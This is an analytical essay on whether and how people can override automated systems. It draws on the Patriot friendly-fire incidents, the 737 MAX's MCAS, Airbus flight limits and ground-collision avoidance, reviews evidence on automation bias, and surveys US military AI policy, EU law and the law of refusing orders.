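The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, estimates that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified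 it.

The crew also had little else to check the screen against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. A member of the crew on the ground could have objected, and the rules allowed them to hold fire, but they had no information showing that the target was a friendly plane. Waiting would have helped, but a real missile might have killed them while they waited.

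After that accident, commanders improvised an override. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check a target again before making a launcher ready to fire. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18.

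Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush. Crew members at those batteries could presumably see which mode they were in, but they would not have thought to question an order to get ready. The same action prepared and released the weapon. A separate command to fire would have let the director prepare it without removing the only safeguard. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch, which Hawley considers unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

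The automation had also done much of what the Army wanted. A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 20,000, it would have produced about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. About 18% of the "missiles" on crews' screens would then have been friendly aircraft, even though the software was right about 99.995% of friendly sorties.

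The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further during the campaign, and probably too far. After the F-18 was lost, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, but no more came during the campaign, so the rule was not tested against them. The rule protected aircraft, but the added call to another service probably broke the timing condition for ballistic missiles, the threat Patriot was there to stop. A better design might set the default separately for each type of target. Hawley complained that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence it.

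Training affected whether Patriot crews could use the controls they had. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The general heading the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught trainees to question how the system classifies targets. Hawley welcomed these changes but wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

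### How the Navy used Aegis

Similar technology can come with quite different oversight. The Navy's Aegis system offers nearly the same modes as Patriot, including one that fires unless someone halts it, but Kahn and colleagues found that Navy staffing and training favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

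That doesn't prove that the Navy's practice is safer. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes made a fatal mistake even though the ship's computer had recorded the data correctly. The two services also faced different threats in different airspace, and comparing a few accidents can't isolate the effect of their training.

Giving the decision to a person makes little difference if the instructions set a dangerous default for cases of doubt. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might fail and told them to send other aircraft to look. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." An aircraft with a broken transponder, like the Tornado, would then count as hostile whether a person or a computer applied the rule.

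### Airbus limits and Boeing warnings

Airliner designers face the opposite question of when a machine should overrule a person. Airbus flight computers normally block commands that would overstress the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing aircraft use "soft" limits, which trigger a warning and make the controls resist, but the pilot can still exceed them.

A hard limit is useful when someone has to act quickly. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how steep a climb is safe, because the computer will give the steepest climb it calculates is safe. But the computer can be wrong about the situation. In 2008, false sensor data led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the aircraft down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. When the captain pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not seem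 to respond at first.

A well-known example also supports Boeing's approach. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control of the plane, which fell about 30,000 feet. They recovered by pulling much harder than its design limit allowed, which damaged the plane but saved nearly everyone from serious injury. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, but it might also have prevented the loss of control, so the case doesn't settle the argument.

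Automatic protection can also leave people unprepared for when it stops. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the usual protection against stalling no longer applied. The crew put the Airbus into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues cite concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, since they rarely had to handle such a situation themselves. The stall warning made the situation worse because it went silent when the measured speed fell very low and sounded again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

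Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if designers apply it consistently and explain it to users. The safety records of both companies support this, but they do not establish which philosophy is better, because the airlines, routes and pilots also differ.

### The system that 737 MAX pilots did not know about

Boeing departed from its own philosophy with MCAS, a function that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX so that the plane would feel to pilots like earlier 737s. It started when a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Fortune (2020) reports that one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. False readings set it off repeatedly in two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

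Pilots had two ways to counter MCAS. Switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed its movement of the tail, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches turned off the tail's electric motor altogether. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the crew manuals, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. In 2016, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had approved removing references to it, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

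The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights with this fault. On the evening before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft, and after several pushes the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he turned the motor off again and flew to the destination. The next crew kept using the switches on the wheel instead. They countered more than 20 pushes over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few.

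An override that removes a fault should leave people with the tools they need to recover from the damage already done. The FAA told pilots about the cutout switches after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew appear to have used them. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the tail. The tail was still set to push the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the plane level. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried to adjust the tail by hand and said it was not working. The recorded data suggest that someone turned the tail's electric motor back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots briefly moved the tail the right way, but five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

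Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. To test this, it moved the tail in a simulator as MCAS would, then observed and timed the pilots' responses. The NTSB found that these tests left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, so the pilots had only a single clear problem to deal with. In the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first.

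In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to a congressional report quoted by Business Jet Traveler. In the two crashes, MCAS's first push lasted nine or ten seconds, so a pilot as slow as the test pilot would have begun to respond only after it had finished. The test involved only one pilot, and Boeing later changed MCAS, but a test pilot is presumably quicker than an average pilot who has never heard of the system. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not change the design or the training because of the test.

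### A system that acts when the pilot does not

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, also takes control without the pilot's approval. It compares the plane's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot has waited longer to pull up than a competent pilot would, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his jet dived. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the software, not the pilot, pulled the jet out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

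An emergency stop could not have helped that student, because he was unconscious. The system works because a pilot almost never wants to fly into the ground, so inaction in the last seconds is good evidence that something is wrong. Its designers also put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every collision. It acts very late, so it seldom interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and a pilot can override it. MCAS, by contrast, acted on a reading that could easily be false and repeated its action after the pilots opposed it.

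An army could build something similar that can only stop strikes, for example by blocking any target on a no-strike list unless a senior officer lifts the block. It would work even if everyone in the chain were tired or afraid to speak. But it would depend on accurate records, which the military did not have for the school in Minab.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Designers can also try to help people notice errors sooner. Most trials of ways to do this involve volunteers or civilian workers, and no armed force seems to have published a trial in a working targeting cell.

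Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Similarly, the Israeli finding that detailed information removed soldiers' aversion to AI doesn't show whether they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easier to check. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and an explanation helped most when the maze was hard to solve unaided. For someone reviewing a target, a dated photograph of the building is probably more useful than a paragraph about why the software classified it as a rocket store.

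Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's has better support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, though they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a unit that went by user satisfaction might drop them. If recording each judgment took two minutes, the target officer's sixty recommendations would take two extra hours a day, and a Patriot crew with one minute couldn't do it. In a targeting cell, recording judgments early would also keep the commander's rank from influencing the analyst's view, provided she writes it down before he gives his.

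Planted test errors help because people stop looking for what they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images like those from baggage scanners. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Airports already insert fictional weapons into the images that security staff see. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, adding one planted error for every 50 recommendations would give a reviewer about 11 errors to find instead of one.

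However, later work by Wolfe's group suggests that rare targets mainly make people less ready to say "yes", without making them much worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. Planted errors may therefore change a reviewer's readiness to object more than his ability to tell bad recommendations from good ones (*d′* in signal detection theory), so he would catch more errors but also block more sound recommendations. An army would also have to make it technically impossible to strike a planted target, because the exercise depends on some people approving it.

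Crude provenance labels can mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) told nearly 5,000 people that certain headlines came from AI. People rated those headlines as less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. A general warning on a report might likewise make a commander doubt good intelligence as well as bad. In Skitka's flight simulations, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. A label should therefore give facts that someone can act on, such as "last image: 2019", though nobody has shown how much that would help in targeting.

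Telling someone to check everything works poorly. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses, which saves time but misses unexpected errors.

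A second reviewer is most useful if he has different data. In the earlier example, 25 of 50 errors came from an old record and were invisible on the screen, and the first checker caught 15 of the other 25. A second checker who looks at the same screen and catches 60% of the remaining visible errors leaves 29 undetected. If he instead has fresh images that expose only half of the outdated records, about 22 remain, even though he finds none of the other errors. The closest large body of evidence comes from breast screening. A 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that a second human reader, with a procedure for settling disagreements, detected slightly more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. Those readers saw the same images, so the review supports independent judgment more than different data. (Palantir's new tool for rechecking intelligence is also a sort of second reviewer.)

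A reporting channel outside the chain of command is too slow to stop a strike, but it can expose a fault that keeps causing errors. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing 92 people. Weeks before, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach and told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has collected more than a million reports, but because they are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how many accidents it has prevented. The sub-postmasters had no independent channel like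 this, and their complaints went to the Post Office itself.

### How to test an override

A test of an override should measure two rates:

- the share of wrong outputs that people stop
- the share of sound outputs that people block

The override rate is much easier to collect, but it measures neither. In this invented example, three units each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20 (2%).

| Unit | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones stopped | Sound ones blocked | Errors that get through |
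|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Unit A's reviewers make no mistakes. Unit B has much worse software, and its reviewers miss most of the software's errors. Unit C's reviewers stop only good recommendations. A low override rate therefore gives an official no grounds for crediting either the software or the staff.

Measuring the two rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A force can mix in test cases whose outputs are already known to be wrong or sound. It can also have a separate team re-examine a random sample of real decisions. The sample has to include recommendations that people approved, because errors that nobody noticed won't appear among the overrides. It also has to be large. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about four mistakes. Small tests can also make a unit look better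 than it is. A unit that catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A test's conditions matter as much as its size. Boeing's simulator sessions left out the alarms that would accompany a real fault, and organisers of a targeting exercise could make the same mistake by giving reviewers one doubtful file and little other work. A better exercise would include the usual workload, false alarms, a broken radio link and some bad recommendations that a commander had already endorsed. Organisers should record how often people stop an error within the time available, since a good average response time can hide many late attempts. They should also continue the exercise after someone uses the override, because the Ethiopian crew's worst difficulties came after they had used the cutout switches.

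Designers still have to weigh the two rates against each other. Philadelphia's strict drug alert would have looked like a success if the researchers had counted the dangerous orders it prevented but not the patients whose treatment it delayed.

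## What do law and military policy require?

A well-designed override helps only if the operator has the authority to use it. Most rules on military AI leave that authority to the commander. They give weapon operators a way to switch a system off but no clear right to do so on their own judgment, and they hardly mention the analysts and target officers who handle recommendations at earlier stages. A European law on delivery and taxi apps gives the strongest protection to people who overrule software.

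### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator is anyone who operates a platform or weapon system, whatever their rank, so this rule applies to some subordinates.

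The directive also sets requirements for operators' screens and controls. The interface must show the system's status, make clear which actions the system will take and which the operator has to take, and give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Operators of weapons that fire unless somebody stops them must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Rules like these might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, when the director did not know what mode his batteries were in.

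But the directive does not specify when an operator may switch a weapon off without asking, or what happens to one who stops a sound attack by mistake. Commanders and the individual services settle those matters through training, doctrine and rules of engagement. The weapon operator in the warehouse case could therefore have a control that fully complies with the directive and still have to call his superior before he holds fire.

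The directive also leaves the word "appropriate" undefined, as the Arms Control Association pointed out when the 2023 version appeared. US officials have long defended this flexibility, arguing that a missile defence crew with seconds to act needs a different arrangement from a staff planning a strike for next week, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon instead of approving each shot. The argument is reasonable, since a fixed requirement for human approval might have left Patriot crews unable to stop ballistic missiles. But without a definition, an operator who had 20 seconds to review a target can't use the directive to show that this was too little time.

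The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Critics argue that this leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven, even though they now influence many more strikes than the typical autonomous weapon does.

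The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people they need to function. A lawyer could argue that software that sends target coordinates to a missile unit is related equipment. The directive covers weapons that use autonomy to cue targets to an operator or prioritize them. It therefore covers a program that highlights targets in a tank gunner's sight, but probably not one that does the same job at headquarters for dozens of different weapons.

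CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software kill chain, which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons and changes to regulation and training. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a wider gap, saying that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This is fair for most of what Maven does but too broad for AI inside weapons, which the directive requires the services to test rigorously, though it doesn't set out detailed protocols.

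One clear benefit of extending the directive to Maven is that designers would have to use data sources that "relevant personnel" can see, audit and explain. At Minab, such a rule might have made the age of the school's record visible to the people who reviewed it.

The directive would do less to prevent hasty approval. Most autonomous weapons need permission from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, skip this review. The directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement and sets no minimum level of scrutiny. If software proposes a building and an officer accepts it after a glance, the officer has presumably selected it under the directive. The missile used would then still count as semi-autonomous and skip the review, even if the software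 did nearly all of the selecting.

Despite the exclusion, the law of war and the rules of engagement apply to any officer who approves a strike, including one who uses Maven. These rules govern what the officer does with a recommendation, but not how engineers design the screen that displays it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. As of late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

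The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that their AI is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not name the people who would take that action, but it does require that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or to prevent its use.

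The updated directive must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Operators could still have a stop button, because a commander can delegate the authority to stop an attack as he does other decisions, but the memorandum doesn't require him to. The part of the memorandum most likely to help subordinates is a training curriculum, due within 120 days, on what current AI can and cannot do. It could help them notice errors, but it wouldn't give them any more power to act on them.

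NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes changes to military targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications".

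A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the passage on AI-initiated actions, because he was describing current practice and the passage comes from a chapter about the future. If AI systems start initiating actions, the people who monitor a system will be the main safeguard against its mistakes. The passages Bloomberg quotes give those people no new authority and leave commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing.

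### An "AI-first" force and its oversight staff

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" warfighting force. Hegseth justified the priority in a speech at SpaceX that month, saying that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not quite do what its users intend. The January strategy also created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute.

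The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI are a weaker kind of requirement. Alissa Czyz of the GAO told NPR that the document is a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its staff should follow it. The 2021 memo lists six tenets, which include monitoring systems in real time and collecting feedback from users. Collecting feedback is about as close as the policy comes to giving subordinates a role in oversight.

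Czyz directed a GAO review, published on 14 October, of how well the Pentagon follows its guidelines for responsible AI. According to NPR's account, carried by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically and to process surveillance.

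- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use.

Contractors use requirements to decide what to build. If the requirements don't include a way for an analyst to flag a bad output, the finished software may well lack one, and adding it later costs more.

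The survey shows that some projects depart from the guidelines, but it covers only ten of more than 300 projects, too few to establish how common this is. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

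The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps staff learn and apply the guidelines. By February 2026 it had filled three and was unlikely to fill the rest. Three people sharing 300 projects would have about 100 each. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly what its AI oversight office has to do and how often it should meet. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

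### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more than the directive does, because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree that people who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that militaries should be able to respond to unintended behavior, for example by deactivating a system.

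In the warehouse case, the declaration would call for training the analyst and the target officer as well as the commander, but it would not require anyone to answer the analyst's note. It is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it.

States have spent more than ten years discussing firmer rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before a review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In 2025 the group's chair circulated a draft based on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase, this wording leaves much to the discretion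 of whoever decides what the context requires.

The Geneva conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

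Participants disagreed about how good the result was. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That number is larger than 100, probably because a state can support negotiations without committing to binding rules on a short timetable.

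The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons. Even a binding treaty limited to those would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, so it might do little to help the people in a targeting chain.

### When a soldier must refuse an order

Existing law requires soldiers to refuse some orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a war crime under orders can escape responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

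The United States has not joined the court, but its military law is similar. A soldier can rely on his orders as a defence unless he knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, members of the armed forces must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war.

These rules apply to the worst orders and do not give subordinates a general right to check the orders they receive. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows courts to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer is punishable by up to five years in prison, or by death in wartime.

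Courts developed the idea of a manifestly unlawful order in cases where the soldier could see what was wrong. In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim who were coming home unaware that a curfew had begun. The judge, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order as a warning that it is forbidden. Lieutenant Calley claimed that he had been ordered to kill the villagers at My Lai, but a court-martial convicted him anyway because anyone could see that the victims were unarmed and under the soldiers' control.

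An order to strike certain coordinates at 9:40 carries no such warning. Whether it is lawful depends on what is in the building and how many civilians are nearby, and the person who carries it out often cannot see these things. When software has merged several sources into a single label, his superiors may not be able to see the label's basis either.

A hidden basis therefore makes it legally safer to obey. The less a subordinate can find out, the harder it is for a prosecutor to show that he knew the order was unlawful or that an ordinary person would have known. If he refuses, the same lack of information makes it harder for him to justify himself. The law can even discourage him from looking, since an analyst who opens the video and sees children can no longer claim that she didn't know. (Some legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge, which reduces this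 incentive but is hard to prove.)

An operator who is right about the facts may still not be justified in refusing an order. Courts judge an attack largely by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out beforehand. If the commander in the warehouse case took all feasible steps to verify the target and still did not learn of the food queue, his order may have been lawful when he gave it. An operator who refused it would probably face trial, where he might argue that he honestly believed the strike would be a crime.

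The operator is legally much safer if he reports the queue. The commander then knows about it and can't rely on the one-page summary as though nobody had contradicted it. Under the law, a challenge is therefore more useful than a refusal, provided that the operator can reach his commander in forty seconds.

Politics can also make refusing riskier. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. The investigation concerned a public statement, not a refusal on duty, but a sergeant who read about it might reasonably become more cautious about refusing an order.

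A German officer who refused fared better. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on a military software project because he considered the Iraq war illegal and his superiors could not rule out that the software would support it. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on grounds of freedom of conscience. A court can therefore protect an officer who refuses to work on software even if he can't prove what it will do. But this protection required a serious decision of conscience, and the ruling took two years, so it would not help an analyst who merely thinks that a system has mislabelled one building.

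### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is probably the most useful rule for the weapon operator. It requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, the duty to cancel or suspend falls above all on the people who carry out the attack.

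So the duty can apply to a pilot or weapon operator even when the original order was lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also treats calling off an attack because of new information as a possible precaution.

But something is "apparent" only when it is fairly clear. The queue outside the warehouse makes it apparent that civilians are there, but not that the rockets are gone. The law also allows some civilian harm if it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. For all the operator knows, the commander expected the queue and decided that the target justified the deaths.

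Adding the number of civilians planners expect near the target would be a small change to the order that could resolve much of this uncertainty. If the order included an estimate of no civilians within 100 metres, an operator who saw fifty people there would know that the plan was based on a mistake. He could suspend the attack without judging whether the target was worth fifty lives, because he would only be reporting that the stated conditions no longer held. Commanders might object that sharing such estimates widely reveals too much about their plans, but a single number need not reveal how they arrived at it.

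### The EU's rules for civilian overseers

European law is more explicit about what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used by employers, public authorities and insurers. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

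Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both could still make the same mistake if they rely on the same poor photograph. The EU or a member state can exempt police and border forces where it considers the rule disproportionate.

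The act can classify software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but only if the software is AI. A program that only follows rules written entirely by people generally does not qualify. The act would therefore probably not have covered two of the civilian failures described earlier, Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's accounts, even though the people harmed needed a working override as much as anyone.

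The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU army could therefore buy targeting software with no stop button without breaching Article 14. For civilian systems, the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

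### Protection for people who override

Unlike Article 14, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects overseers whose managers object to their overrides. It covers digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign work to couriers and drivers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these people for doing that job. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

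| | US Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it equips | Commanders and weapon operators | Assigned overseers | Assigned overseers |
| Rules on the design of controls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Express authority to override | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from punishment for overriding | No | No | Yes |

The discipline that UnitedHealth's care coordinators allegedly faced would be illegal under the protection in the last row if they worked for a European platform and had a comparable oversight role. But a platform could still reward reviewers for working fast, or avoid assigning oversight to people who override often, and a reviewer would have trouble proving why he had been passed over.

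Both European laws protect or equip the people an organisation has chosen as overseers. A support clerk who happens to notice that the software has confused two couriers gains no power to correct it. (EU law on whistleblowers may protect him if he reports a breach of the law, but many errors are not breaches.)

Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand a written explanation and ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must then give a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. This is close to a legal right to challenge an output, but the reply can come after the platform has acted, and a suspended courier may lose two weeks' income while waiting.

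## Should subordinates be able to override the system at all?

The EU's protection for people who overrule platform software assumes that their overrides do more good than harm. Many officers would dispute that this holds for weapons, and some of the best evidence on overrides supports their view.

### The case for leaving the decision to the commander

Armies give one person the decision partly so that person has to answer for it. Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer, explains in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that the US Army's targeting manual gives commanders final authority over targets and acceptable risk. If six people below the commander could each cancel a strike, he could no longer answer for whether it happened. When a strike went wrong, he could also point out that nobody had vetoed it. The target officer who skimmed the warehouse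 file would then share the blame for the deaths, so a veto might leave subordinates worse off.

Delay also helps the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, as Fecteau notes, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could strike them. An enemy who learned that a crowd at the door stops a strike might also deliberately gather people there.

An enemy could bribe or deceive anyone who has a veto. If 200 people can halt an operation and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is disloyal (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Panic is probably more common than treason, and an operator who has just watched a strike kill civilians may halt the next five strikes for no good reason.

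Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They judge it by how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He wants leaders to decide before the battle, as a matter of policy, how many missed threats to accept for each civilian death avoided. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is malfunctioning instead of second-guessing individual strikes.

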